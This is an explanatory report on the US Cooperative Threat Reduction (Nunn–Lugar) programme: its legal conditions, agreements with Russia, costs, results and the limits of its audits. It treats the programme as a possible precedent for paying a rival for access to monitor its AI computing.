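# Paying a rival for access: Cooperative Threat Reduction and the monitoring of AI computing

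## Why did the United States pay to dismantle Soviet weapons?

Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is a US Department of Defense programme that pays to secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in other countries. Congress created it in December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. People still call it Nunn–Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. For two decades most of its work took place in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, where it paid for warhead railcars, the destruction of missiles and submarines, and a plant to destroy chemical weapons. In return, American officials received limited rights to visit sites and check how the recipients used the help.

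Those rights make the programme a possible precedent for AI. A government that wanted to monitor a rival's AI computing (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems) might also offer to pay for access. Whether the precedent holds depends on what the United States was paying for.

### What the Soviet collapse left behind

In 1991 the Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, roughly 12,000 of them strategic (long-range) and 15,000 tactical (shorter-range). It also had some 40,000 tons of chemical weapons. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the Pentagon's history of the programme, reprints a January 1992 estimate of the strategic forces in each new state. The last column totals the missile and bomber warheads.

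| State | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Bombers | Strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,064 | 940 | 101 | 7,449 |
| Ukraine | 176 | 0 | 44 | 1,868 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 | 0 | 40 | 1,360 |
| Belarus | 81 | 0 | 0 | 81 |

On paper Ukraine was now the world's third-largest nuclear power and Kazakhstan the fourth, but it was unclear who controlled the weapons. Colonel General Vladimir Mikhtyuk commanded the 43rd Rocket Army, which had 35,000 men and more than 1,300 warheads. His bases were in Ukraine and Belarus, and his orders came from Moscow. He later recalled that Russia ran the control and communication systems but could not move or eliminate weapons outside its own borders, while the other republics could not use the weapons but wanted to share ownership of them. In January 1992 Ukraine's president asked him and his men to swear allegiance to Ukraine. Mikhtyuk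 declined because his army answered to a joint command of the former Soviet states, formed only weeks earlier.

A deliberate attack looked less likely than it had for decades. In July 1991 Presidents George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut each side from about 10,200 strategic warheads to 6,000 over seven years. That autumn both men also announced that they would withdraw or eliminate thousands of tactical weapons without waiting for a treaty. The greater worry was the people and institutions that looked after the weapons. A coup had failed in August, the republics were breaking away, and the scientists, engineers and soldiers of the weapons complex might go unpaid. When Secretary of State James Baker reached Moscow in December, electricity was intermittent, people were hoarding food and inflation was rampant.

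Congress put this diagnosis into law in the programme's legal basis, a title of the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. Its findings list three dangers, and an attack ordered from Moscow is not among them. The first is that the weapons might end up divided among the republics in an unsafe or destabilising way. The second is that someone might seize, steal, sell or use a weapon or its components. The third is that weapons, components and know-how might spread from Soviet territory across the world.

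### How the Act passed

In the autumn of 1991 Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, first proposed a package of food, medical supplies and technical help with dismantling weapons, but it died in committee. In November Nunn and Lugar invited 20 senators to breakfast to hear Ashton Carter, a physicist who had co-written a Harvard study of the Soviet arsenal. Carter told them to look beyond the warheads to the system that kept them safe: the closed cities, special trains, storage depots, maintenance routines and central command. He argued that if the Soviet Union broke up, only Russia would have the technical means to run that system to an acceptable standard. He recommended that the United States help with moving and dismantling warheads and storing what was left. Nunn later called the briefing the main conceptual basis for the law.

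Members of Congress raised two objections, and both lasted as long as the programme did. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, a 2012 review by Congress's own research arm, records that some members regarded the money as foreign aid and wanted to spend it on American forces instead. Some also argued that the aid would let the Soviet Union shift its own funds from dismantling old weapons to building new ones, a problem known as fungibility. Senator Joe Biden said that the United States would be "assisting ourselves", which answered the first objection but not the second.

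The Senate nevertheless approved the measure, by 84 to 6 according to Harahan and 86 to 8 according to the Congressional Research Service, and Bush signed it on 12 December 1991. The law was cautious and appropriated no new money. It allowed but did not require the President to transfer up to $400 million from existing defence accounts for fiscal year 1992. The help was to draw on American technology and technicians where feasible. The President could ask for repayment where he thought it appropriate, and Congress told him to encourage payment in oil or minerals.

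### How the work grew

The Pentagon spent little in the first year, although many members of Congress had imagined Americans flying in to safeguard and dismantle weapons quickly. Several US agencies had to agree on policy, and the United States had to negotiate a legal agreement with each recipient country before it could spend money there.

Much of the early help was equipment. The Pentagon supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit, security improvements for railcars and gear for responding to accidents. Later it paid for entire projects. From fiscal year 1995 to 2011, Congress provided $355.4 million for weapons transportation security, which supported warhead trains and new railcars. The Pentagon also funded the design and construction of the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye in Russia. Projects this large needed contractors, and the Defense Threat Reduction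 Agency, which carries out the programme for the Pentagon, came to manage the contracts.

The mandate widened too. In a follow-up law, the U.S. Congress added contacts between the armed forces and help with demilitarisation. In 1994 it allowed spending on environmental clean-up and housing for demobilised officers, but the next Congress banned both. Around the same time, the Departments of Energy and State took over the projects that relied on their expertise and funded them from their own budgets.

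Congress resisted work outside the former Soviet Union until the defence act for fiscal year 2004, which allowed up to $50 million for short-term projects elsewhere. The first was in Albania, whose government had asked for help with newly found chemical weapons. According to *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, the Albanian defence ministry announced in July 2007 that it had destroyed the stockpile. Congress then dropped the short-term restriction, and by 2022 the programme was working with more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022). Biological work made up nearly 60% of the budget request for fiscal year 2016.

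### Three aims, two of them in the Act

The money served three aims, and only two of them are among the purposes that Congress wrote into the 1991 Act.

One aim was to destroy weapons that the recipients already had to give up. START obliged the Soviet Union's successors to eliminate missiles, silos, bombers and submarines, and according to Harahan, the programme began with the decision to help the four states meet those obligations. The first purpose Congress listed was to "destroy nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, and other weapons".

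Another reason was to keep weapons and their ingredients out of the wrong hands. In the Act, Congress authorised help to transport, store, disable and safeguard weapons "in connection with their destruction", and to set up "verifiable safeguards" against their proliferation. The authorising clause does not mention stocks of uranium or plutonium outside weapons. The Clinton administration later restated the purpose to include weapons components and "weapons-usable materials", and the Department of Energy built a large programme around this broader purpose. According to an Energy Department description from April 2004, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006), the programme included 115 sites, 51 holding nuclear material and 64 holding warheads.

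The third aim was to see inside closed sites. Congress did not list this as a purpose, but before a country could receive aid, the President had to certify that it was committed to "facilitating United States verification of weapons destruction" under the programme. This condition covered only weapons destroyed with American help and gave no general right to inspect the rest of the arsenal. Openness became a stated goal only under President George W. Bush, whose officials added "increase transparency" to the programme's objectives. The Congressional Research Service calls this something of a departure, because earlier administrations had raised such matters in private meetings without tying them to the programme's goals.

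The United States set out to get rid of weapons and to guard what remained, not to buy access. It wanted enough access to know that the work was done. That order of priorities matters when citing Nunn–Lugar as a case of paying for monitoring.

### What it cost and what it achieved

Congress authorised about $8.8 billion for the Defense Department's programme from fiscal year 1992 to 2012. Appropriations for the Defense, Energy and State Department programmes together came to more than $13 billion by March 2012. The Energy Department's work on securing nuclear materials cost around $6.4 billion between fiscal years 1993 and 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015). These figures cover all the recipient states, not just Russia, and in later years include some work elsewhere.

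The main record of results is the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), whose last update runs through 31 May 2013.

| Item | Held around 1994 | Eliminated by 31 May 2013 | Programme's target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
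| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Chemical agent (metric tons) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 5,477 |

By the same date the programme had supported 616 train shipments of warheads and improved security at 24 warhead storage sites. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons left.

The top row counts deactivated warheads, which had not necessarily been taken apart. The Pentagon was paying for trains to carry them to storage or dismantlement sites. The agency also reported its progress as a percentage of its own targets, so it put chemical weapons destruction at 75.4% when about a tenth of the declared stock had been destroyed. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2012), from June of that year, listed 902 destroyed intercontinental missiles, or 86.6% of the goal. Eleven months later the total had risen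 to 926, but the agency had raised the target, so the percentage had fallen to 71.9. The warhead count fell by three over the same period, so someone must have revised it.

The larger gap is that the scorecard records what the recipients eliminated with American help but cannot show what they would have eliminated without it. There is some reason to think that many missiles would have been destroyed anyway. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles between 1988 and 1991 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, before Nunn–Lugar existed, and START then required its successors to make further cuts. But the successor states were much poorer than the Soviet Union had been. The leaders of Belarus and Ukraine told Baker in December 1991 that they wanted American expertise, and Russian requests for help increased after the rouble collapsed in 1998. The aid probably made destruction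 faster and safer, and it may have mattered most for guarding weapons and materials, where Moscow faced no treaty deadline. Nunn and Lugar concede in their foreword to Harahan's history that it is impossible to determine what tragedies the programme averted.

### Transparency is not verification

American officials learned a good deal about Russian weapons sites through the programme, but this was mostly transparency, which is weaker than verification. Transparency is information or access that raises confidence in what a state is doing without proving compliance. Verification is monitoring that is highly likely to detect a significant breach of an agreed limit.

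The United States paid to move Russian warheads by train to safer storage or to dismantlement, and it asked for more transparency about the shipments it was funding. The two governments disagreed over this request, and the shipments stopped from November 2004 to May 2005 while they worked it out. Better information about a shipment gives the donor more confidence that its money is moving warheads as planned, but the donor still does not know how many warheads Russia has or whether it is building new ones.

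The INF Treaty is a good example of verification. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, and each side declared what it had and where. American teams of ten then went to Soviet bases and recorded the number, type and location of every missile and launcher due for elimination. Other teams watched the Soviets cut up, blow up or test-launch each one. Inspectors came back afterwards to confirm that the support buildings were gone, and they could make a small number of surprise visits to any of the 114 Soviet sites that the treaty covered. The method worked because it combined a clear limit, a declared starting figure and surprise visits whose location a cheat could not predict.

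START applied the same approach to strategic forces, with constantly updated data, on-site inspections and remote surveillance. Its inspectors checked whether Russia was within its treaty limits. CTR audits confirmed that American equipment was where it should be and was being used as intended, so a team could account for every item and still learn nothing about the size of the arsenal. Because the two systems were separate, treaty monitoring could continue after Russia's defence ministry left CTR in 2013. Joint work on dismantling missiles and moving warheads ended, but the United States went on monitoring Russia's deployed strategic forces under New START, the 2010 successor treaty, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2015.

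## What did each side promise, and how was the money paid?

Congress set conditions for aid to former Soviet states, and the President had to certify that a country met them. The United States and that country then signed an umbrella agreement, which fixed the general legal terms, followed by an implementing agreement for each project or group of projects. After that the Pentagon could sign contracts, and it paid the contractors when they delivered.

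### What Congress required

Under the 1991 Act, a state could not receive help with destroying its weapons until the President certified that it was committed to six things. The National Research Council reprints the list, which in plainer words runs:

1. putting substantial resources of its own into dismantling or destroying the weapons;
2. forgoing military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed;
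3. not using fissile material or other parts from destroyed warheads in new ones;
4. facilitating US verification of the weapons destruction that the programme supported;
5. complying with all relevant arms control agreements;
6. observing internationally recognised human rights, including the protection of minorities.

Only the condition on verification deals with access. The limit on modernisation addressed the fungibility problem, but American officials could not check it at a dismantling site and had to rely on intelligence and on inspections under START and other treaties. Congress also asked that a government be committed to the conditions rather than that it comply with them, so the President had to judge the government's intentions, and the Act gave him no test for doing so.

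A 1993 law made the certification yearly. The President also had to tell Congress, at least 15 days before committing any funds, how much he planned to spend and on what. By 2004 Congress had passed 25 pieces of legislation governing the programme, according to *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

### The umbrella agreement

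Russia and the United States signed their umbrella agreement in Washington on 17 June 1992. It was to run for seven years, and in 1999 they extended it for seven more. In the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), where SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement", the United States promised to help Russia destroy weapons, move and store them safely before they were destroyed, and prevent proliferation. The agreement specified no sum, and all the aid depended on Congress voting the money.

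Russia's promises were longer and more specific. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and the last column shows what would then remain in force.

| Subject | What Russia accepted | After termination |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the aid | To use it only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass it outside the two governments without written US consent | Continues indefinitely |
| Liability | To bring no claims for damage to Russian property or harm to Russian personnel, except under a contract, and to take responsibility for third-party claims | Continues indefinitely |
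| Immunity | To give US government employees the same protection as an embassy's administrative and technical staff | Continues indefinitely |
| Tax and customs | To charge no tax on the work, and no duty on imports for it | Continues indefinitely |
| Security | To take reasonable steps to protect the aid from seizure or conversion | Continues indefinitely |
| Examination | To let US officials examine how it used the aid, on site "if possible", and inspect the records | Records only, for three years |

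The aid was exempt from Russian taxes and customs duties. Otherwise, part of the American appropriation would have gone to the Russian treasury as cash whenever Russia charged duty on an imported crane or taxed a contractor's fees. Russian officials still had to apply the exemption. When Moscow reorganised its government in early 2004, it also reorganised the committee that handled tax and customs for the programme. GAO found that work on the chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye then had to wait for equipment to clear customs.

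The liability terms were very broad. They made no exception for negligence by an American contractor, and they became a point of dispute when the agreement ended in 2013.

Russia conceded less on access. The words "if possible" meant that it could keep a site closed without breaking the agreement, and the two governments still had to agree on procedures for visits. The right of access would also end with the agreement, while the other obligations would last longer. Russia would have to use American equipment properly forever, but the United States would no longer have the right to inspect it.

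### From agreement to project

The implementing agreements set out what the United States would supply. An early one, signed on 30 July 1992, dealt with chemical weapons, and the Pentagon later ran the Shchuch'ye project under it. Ledogar (1992) sent the agreement's full text to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, in *Letter dated 3 August 1992 from the Representative of the United States*.

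The Pentagon agreed to help a Russian presidential committee "at no cost", up to $25 million including transport. It firmly committed only to a plan for destroying the weapons, detectors and alarms, training for Russian engineers at American plants, and demonstrations of protective equipment. It could also choose to provide laboratories, medical facilities or mobile destruction systems. The committee had ten days to confirm that each delivery met the specification, and had to return anything that did not.

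In return, the committee agreed to use the help only for destroying chemical weapons. Pentagon officials could audit the help up to three times a year with 30 days' notice, again on site only "if possible". They could also visit Pentagon contractors' work sites to monitor progress and check that the contractors were meeting their terms. The clause on those visits had no yearly limit and no "if possible", so on paper they gave the Americans better access than audits did. In practice, recipient governments demanded 30 days' notice and prior approval for almost all visits, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001).

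Nowhere in the agreement did Russia promise to destroy a given quantity of chemical weapons by a given date.

The two sides also had to sign an amendment each year to update a project's funding, so a recipient had many chances to delay it. Russia took more than 18 months to sign an implementing agreement on moving and securing warheads, because it did not want to reveal the location of storage sites it planned to close. In 2004 Kazakhstan took more than six months to sign the yearly amendment for biological projects, which slowed security work at its research institutes.

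### Goods and services instead of cash

Under these agreements Russia received "material, training or services" rather than money for its budget. The reason was probably partly political, since members of Congress who disliked foreign aid, or who feared that Moscow would spend the money on new weapons, could accept equipment more easily than cash. The Act's preference for American technology and technicians also meant that much of the money went to American firms.

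In the first years, the Pentagon bought cranes, trucks and cutting tools and shipped them to the recipients. Equipment made up 45% of the aid in 1994 but less than 1% in 2000, according to GAO. By then the Pentagon had committed about $2.5 billion in total, including $340 million for equipment. The change began in the mid-1990s, when recipients said they could no longer afford to finish the dismantling themselves and were falling behind schedule. The Pentagon therefore began hiring American companies to coordinate the work, and from 2001 five prime contractors and their subcontractors carried out most projects. At sensitive sites that Americans could not easily enter, it often hired local contractors directly.

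Aid in kind is harder to divert than cash, but it still frees money the recipient would have spent on the job. In 2001 the Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal auditor, found that Russia and Ukraine could also earn about $72.8 million from salvaged materials and commercial by-products of the work. The two sides had no agreement on how to use that revenue, according to a summary in the National Academies' *DOD Inspector General Audits*.

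### Payment on acceptance

The Pentagon's service contracts with recipient countries were firm-fixed-price, meaning that the two sides agreed the price and milestones in advance. The Pentagon could authorise payment only after a US government representative had inspected and accepted the contractor's work. If the job cost more than expected, the contractor normally bore the loss. Between October 2000 and February 2001, programme managers made 70 visits to recipient countries and inspected and accepted work on 13 of them.

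These payment terms gave people on the Russian side their own reason to want inspections. A shipyard could not collect payment until an American official was satisfied that it had cut up the submarine. If the yard missed a milestone, the United States did not pay.

But the official checked only the contracted work, not the rest of Russia's arsenal. His acceptance also could not prevent the Pentagon from ordering the wrong thing.

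### Two plants for rocket fuel

The Pentagon did order the wrong thing, twice, at a combined cost of about $195 million.

In 1993 Russia asked for help disposing of heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel, from missiles it was scrapping under arms control agreements. Russian officials said their storage tanks were full. The Pentagon first planned to supply equipment for burning 30,000 metric tons of fuel and 123,000 of oxidiser. In 1994 it agreed instead to finance plants that would turn both into commercial products. In January 2002, when the Pentagon was ready to test the almost completed fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, Russian space officials revealed that nearly all the fuel had gone to the commercial space programme. The United States had spent $95.5 million on the plants. That September the DoD Inspector General reported that delay in deciding what to do with the fuel plant was costing more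 than $197,000 a month, and suggested asking Russia to put its proceeds from the fuel towards threat reduction.

The Pentagon may have been warned of this before it agreed to build anything. Its officials told GAO that the Russians had said their space programme could not use the fuel. But the DoD Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003) records that as early as December 1992 Russian officials mentioned plans to use some of it for space launches. The implementing agreement did not require Russia to supply any fuel, and it gave the Americans no right to inspect the tanks. The Pentagon had also made its agreement with the Russian Aviation and Space Agency, although the defence ministry controlled the fuel.

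The other plant was to destroy solid rocket motors. It was first planned for Perm, where residents objected on environmental grounds. In February 1998 the project moved to Votkinsk, and residents there objected too. In July 2002 Russian space officials promised the land by September, but in January 2003 Russia wrote that the regional government had refused to provide it. By then the United States had spent $99.7 million. The implementing agreement did not require Russia to obtain the land, and the Pentagon did not list land as a risk in its project plans until 2002. The Pentagon had also awarded one contract for all the design and construction, with no mechanism for ending the project if costs rose or the schedule slipped.

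In December 2003 the DoD Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon could have managed these risks better by defining Russia's duties in the implementing agreements. The existing agreements did not require Russia to use everything the Pentagon provided, to supply the material for the plants to process, or to give the United States enough access to verify that Russia was using the help as intended.

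This is persuasive for the liquid fuel, because regular checks would have shown the tanks emptying while the plant was being built. It is less persuasive for the rocket motors, because Moscow could have promised in writing to obtain the land and a regional government could still have refused. The better protection there was to hold back most of the money until Russia had the permits. Congress required this in the defence act for fiscal year 2004. The Pentagon could not commit more than 40% of a construction project's cost before it had the permits needed to start building, unless the Secretary of Defense decided that an exception was in the national interest.

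The Pentagon also began to divide projects into phases and draw up joint plans that listed what each side had to do. Russia agreed to eliminate a set number of solid rocket motors in 2004 and 2005. But the amended agreements contained no remedies if Russia failed to perform. The Inspector General had asked for such remedies, and the Pentagon's policy office replied that they might not be good policy.

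### Could Washington stop paying?

Without agreed remedies, the main sanction was to stop the work. But the United States wanted the work done, and stopping it over a dispute about money could leave a missile in its silo.

Washington cut off Cooperative Threat Reduction aid to Belarus in 1997, when the country lost its certification over the human rights record of its president, Alexander Lukashenko. By then the United States had little to lose, because the last nuclear missiles in Belarus had left for Russia in November 1996. The cut-off did not change the way Lukashenko governed.

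Much more was at stake in Russia. In 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements, because of doubts about the country's chemical and biological weapons. New projects stalled, and Congress responded by letting the President waive the conditions. Analysts have debated this waiver power, according to the Congressional Research Service.

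Congress withheld money for longer from the plant at Shchuch'ye. The plant was to destroy 5,460 metric tons of nerve agent, held in nearly two million artillery shells and more than 800 missile and rocket warheads. The Pentagon expected it to cost $887.3 million. Congress barred the Pentagon from spending any money from fiscal year 2000 onwards on planning, designing or building the plant until Russia met several conditions. These included full disclosure of Russia's chemical weapons stockpile and a Russian law allowing a single site to destroy all the nerve agent. In July 2001 Moscow adopted a resolution that allowed other depots to send their weapons to Shchuch'ye, but Washington was not satisfied that Russia had fully disclosed its stockpile.

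Congress then allowed a waiver, which President Bush used on 10 January 2003, and construction began in March. GAO places the waiver in fiscal year 2004, but the Inspector General's date fits better with the start of construction. The freeze may have encouraged Moscow to change its rules on where it could destroy nerve agent, but it did not produce the disclosure, which would have required Moscow to reveal secrets. The Pentagon hurried once funding resumed, and by June 2003 it had started building with only 13 of the 38 design approvals it needed from Russian officials.

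Large investments made threats to suspend aid harder to believe. In June 2003 the Deputy Secretary of Defense warned the atomic energy ministry that he might do so in a dispute over the nearly finished Mayak storage facility. The ministry did not sign the amendment he wanted, but the Pentagon still completed the building that December. In 2005 even Senator Lugar introduced a bill to repeal the certification requirement and the funding restrictions on Shchuch'ye.

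The Pentagon had more success when it asked for less. From March to June 2004 it halted new construction at Shchuch'ye until Russia stopped insisting on design changes to a boiler house. Russia gave up little by dropping that demand, and the United States could accept a delay of a few months. The Pentagon could also abandon a project before it had built anything. In 2003 it dropped a project, still in development, to eliminate SS-24 missiles in Ukraine because it considered the Ukrainians' preferred method too risky.

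## What could American auditors see, and what did their visits prove?

At most sites, American officials could see the equipment and work the United States had paid for, but at Russia's nuclear warhead depots they had to rely on photographs taken by Russian officials. The Pentagon checked its aid through formal audits, working visits by the people who ran the projects, and intelligence. The agreements gave the United States a right to the audits, but by 2001 the Pentagon was learning more from the working visits.

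Much of what is known about these checks comes from a review that Congress ordered and GAO published in June 2001.

### A formal audit from start to finish

Pentagon officials used their judgement to choose which projects would get a formal audit, or "audit and examination". They considered the equipment's value, the risk that someone would lose, misuse or divert it, when a team had last checked it, and whether the site was accessible. They could not always tell GAO why they had scheduled a particular audit. The team leader then picked the sites to visit and the items to count, with advice from the project's manager and contractors, and a director approved the plan.

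The team could visit only after giving the usual 30 days' notice and getting the host's approval. Each project could be audited at most three times a year.

In early 2001 GAO staff went with an audit team to the Reutov Business Development Center in Russia, which had about $270,000 worth of American office equipment. The team met the officials who used the equipment, counted all the high-value items and looked through training documents. It did not consider whether the centre was run efficiently or served the programme's aims, because that was not part of an audit team's job.

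A host that had approved a visit could still close part of the site. In September 2000 a team went to Kazakhstan to check export-control equipment, and its hosts kept it out of two buildings on security grounds.

The findings went into a yearly report to Congress, which was less thorough than the checks behind it. The report for 1999 was due on 31 January 2000 but arrived on 17 January 2001, and all five earlier reports had also been late. The 1999 report had current and complete data on nearly $1.5 billion of aid, a little over two-thirds of the total. Pentagon officials said the rest had gone on equipment bought in the recipient countries or not yet shipped, and on costs such as travel. The report gave the value of contractors' services but often did not assess whether the services were satisfactory. In September 1997 GAO had asked for fuller data on projects that the State and Energy Departments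 ran with the programme's money, but the Pentagon included only some of it in its next report.

### Working visits and intelligence

Project managers had more reasons to travel than auditors did. They went to settle technical problems, check progress, look at equipment and accept finished work. They made 70 visits between October 2000 and February 2001, and inspected American equipment or materials on 30 of them. The Pentagon carried out only 14 formal audits in all of 2000. Managers had not routinely written up their visits before, but under a new reporting system they documented 69 of the 70.

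Contractors were there even more often. At Sergiev Posad in Russia, where the two countries tested gates and sensors for nuclear depots, the American contractor kept US staff on site and sent the Pentagon weekly reports.

Another American contractor maintained the equipment in all the recipient countries and kept a database of where each item was, what it was worth and when it had been serviced. It also recorded every visit that a host refused. From May 2000 to April 2001 it scheduled 361 visits, and the hosts refused nine (2.5%), all to Russian sites for eliminating strategic weapons. The contractor presumably did not ask to visit depots it knew were closed, so the low refusal rate applies to places that were already open in principle. Even so, it suggests that hosts seldom turned away someone who had come to repair their equipment.

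The programme relied for intelligence on the Weapons Intelligence, Nonproliferation, and Arms Control Center, which analysed information about the aid from across the US intelligence agencies. Its findings went to Congress in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge how much they added. The centre also assessed whether a proposed project might strengthen the recipient's armed forces, something an inventory could not show.

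### Auditing by photograph

Russia did not allow Americans into its nuclear warhead storage sites, but it wanted American equipment for the warheads. In January 1995 General Yevgeny Maslin, who headed the defence ministry directorate responsible for warheads, asked for 150 "super containers" to carry them by rail. According to Harahan, the containers could withstand armour-piercing bullets and fire of up to 800°C, and had sensors to prevent unauthorised access. The Pentagon agreed that April to supply them.

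To check equipment at the depots, the two governments negotiated a separate agreement on photographic audits. GAO describes the procedure:

1. The American team met the Russian officials who would take the pictures.
2. The team told them how to photograph the equipment and gave them a unique identifier that had to appear in every picture.
3. The officials photographed the equipment at the closed site, using cameras and film that the programme had supplied.
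4. They brought the pictures back to the team, which was waiting for them.
5. The team compared the pictures with inventory lists kept by the Pentagon and by the Russians.

One photograph from January 2001 shows a super container with the identifier taped to its side. Another shows a fire engine and a small tractor. The Pentagon accepted both as proof that the equipment was at a warhead depot. Russia sometimes brought equipment, such as the railcars that carried warheads, to another location where Americans could look at it in person.

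The identifier was mainly useful for showing that a picture was new. The visiting team supplied it, so the Russians could not hand over photographs from an earlier audit. The identifier was much less useful against other kinds of cheating. GAO watched one of these audits but did not test whether a host could fool the team, so the answers below are inferred from the procedure.

| Deception | Would the photographs reveal it? |
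|---|---|
| Handing over an old photograph | Yes, because the new identifier would be missing |
| Hiding the sale or loss of an item | Probably, unless officials could find a substitute |
| Photographing one item several times and counting it as several | Only if a serial number or other marking was visible |
| Photographing an item at a different site | Only if the background gave it away |
| Bringing an item back just for the audit | No, and 30 days' notice allowed time to do it |
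| Using an item for another purpose between audits | No |

The Pentagon therefore claimed too much when it treated a photograph as proof of location. A picture of a labeled container shows that the container existed and that someone could reach it that day. GAO was more cautious, saying that the aid for which the Pentagon could not give reasonable assurance was generally equipment at sites with restricted or no access, including the warhead depots.

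How much this mattered depended on the item. Russia had good reason to use the super containers for warheads, since they protected its own weapons and had few other uses. A fire engine or a tractor would have been easier to use elsewhere.

### What GAO concluded in 2001

GAO carried out its review between October 2000 and May 2001. Its staff interviewed four of the six main programme managers and five of the eight audit team leaders, read all the audit trip reports for 1999 and 2000, and accompanied a team on two audits in Russia. This work gave them a good understanding of the Pentagon's procedures but little direct evidence of how recipients used the equipment.

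GAO concluded that the Pentagon had "reasonable, but not absolute, assurance" that recipients were using most of the aid, at least 95% by value, as intended. Equipment in places that Americans could not enter or did not visit made up less than 5%.

These percentages refer to all the aid, but only $340 million of the $2.5 billion that the Pentagon had committed was for equipment. Services were easier to account for because payment depended on acceptance. Five per cent of the total would be $125 million, more than a third of the equipment's value. The true figure was lower, but a large share of the equipment could have gone unseen without contradicting GAO's conclusion.

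GAO sorted the sites by how much access Americans had:

| Access | Sites | What Americans could do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Russian sites for storing and transporting warheads | Check photographs, or inspect some items elsewhere |
| Restricted | Russian sites for eliminating missiles and bombers and for storing fissile material | Send project managers, but not audit teams |
| Unrestricted | Sites for destroying chemical weapons in Russia and for eliminating strategic weapons in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, among others | Send both, usually with the host's prior approval |

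Russia had refused to admit audit teams to restricted sites since 1999, which the Pentagon considered a violation of the agreements, but it usually let project managers in. Secrecy alone does not explain the difference, because managers could see much of what auditors could. Managers could also solve problems and approve payments, whereas audits brought the host no benefit. That may be part of the reason, although the two governments were also in dispute over the rules for audits.

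The dispute disrupted the audit schedule. The Pentagon planned 23 audits for 2000 and carried out 14. It cancelled or postponed the other nine, mainly because of the disagreement with Russia. Of the 13 planned for Russia itself, seven did not take place. (GAO gives the overall figures for the calendar year in its main text and for the fiscal year in an appendix.)

### Did the formal audits add anything?

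The seven Russian audits had not happened, but Pentagon officials told GAO that this did not matter because they could account for the equipment in other ways. GAO largely agreed, finding that many of the audits in 2000 added little to what the Pentagon already knew from its managers and from intelligence.

GAO's example was a site in Ukraine for eliminating strategic weapons, where the United States had supplied 33 dump trucks. A project manager visited in October 2000, saw 16 of the trucks and used records to account for the rest. In December an audit team saw 17 at the same site and also used records for the rest.

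This is good evidence of duplication, but not that a second check was pointless. The officials who said they could do without the audits were responsible for the programme, and an audit is supposed to let someone else look. The problem in Ukraine was that the audit team repeated the manager's method. It would have learned something new if it had insisted on seeing the trucks the manager had missed.

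GAO wanted the Pentagon to keep the audits but, if necessary, make fewer visits and aim them at the projects that other checks covered least well. It also wanted the teams to assess whether projects were efficient and effective. The Pentagon agreed and developed a risk score for each project based on ten criteria, but did not say how or when the teams would start assessing results.

Pentagon officials accepted that the audits added little in their current form but argued that the United States should keep its right to carry them out. They were probably correct. Managers have a reason to visit only while there is work to manage, and the host has less reason to admit them after the last payment. A right to audit does not depend on the host still wanting something. In practice, the right was less useful than this suggests. Neither managers nor auditors were still checking $3.1 million worth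 of equipment that Russia had received under a programme that had since finished. Russia had also shown since 1999 that it could turn audit teams away and keep the projects going.

### Why accounting for the aid did not account for the arsenal

The 95% figure covers American goods and services, not Russian weapons. A photograph of a super container did not show whether there was a warhead inside. After a decade of American aid, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) still put Russia's stockpile at an estimated 18,000 to 25,000 warheads.

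Congress wanted both kinds of information. It had told the Pentagon to include details of Russia's tactical nuclear warheads in the 1999 report on how recipients used the aid. The Pentagon left those details out of the report and sent them to Congress separately.

Russia would not tell the Pentagon how many depots it had or where they were. It said only that it needed 123 kilometres of fencing for 52 locations, and the Pentagon used this to estimate how much help the depots needed. The Pentagon bought all the fencing and began delivering it in late 1997. The Russian defence ministry had agreed to put it up at its own expense, and in spring 2002 it reported installing 42 kilometres but did not identify the sites. The Pentagon thought that installation cost about $1 million per kilometre, and it would not pay to install the rest unless it got access.

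Accounting for equipment also did not show whether a project was working. At the rocket fuel plant in Krasnoyarsk, an audit team could have found every piece of American machinery in place even though there was almost no fuel left for it to process.

### What changed after 2001

Until early 2003, Russia had let Pentagon staff visit only two of its warhead depots, to demonstrate how they would assess and improve security. That February, the Pentagon and the Russian defence ministry signed an agreement allowing limited visits to depots where the ministry wanted help. GAO reported that by June 2005 Russia had admitted Americans to some of them.

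The prospect of better security systems may have helped. The Pentagon had signed an $83 million contract for work at eight depots, but it would not install the full systems unless it could enter the sites to design them. GAO noted that American officials wanted to see only the perimeters, entry points and guard buildings, where most of the equipment would go. They did not ask to enter the bunkers that held the warheads.

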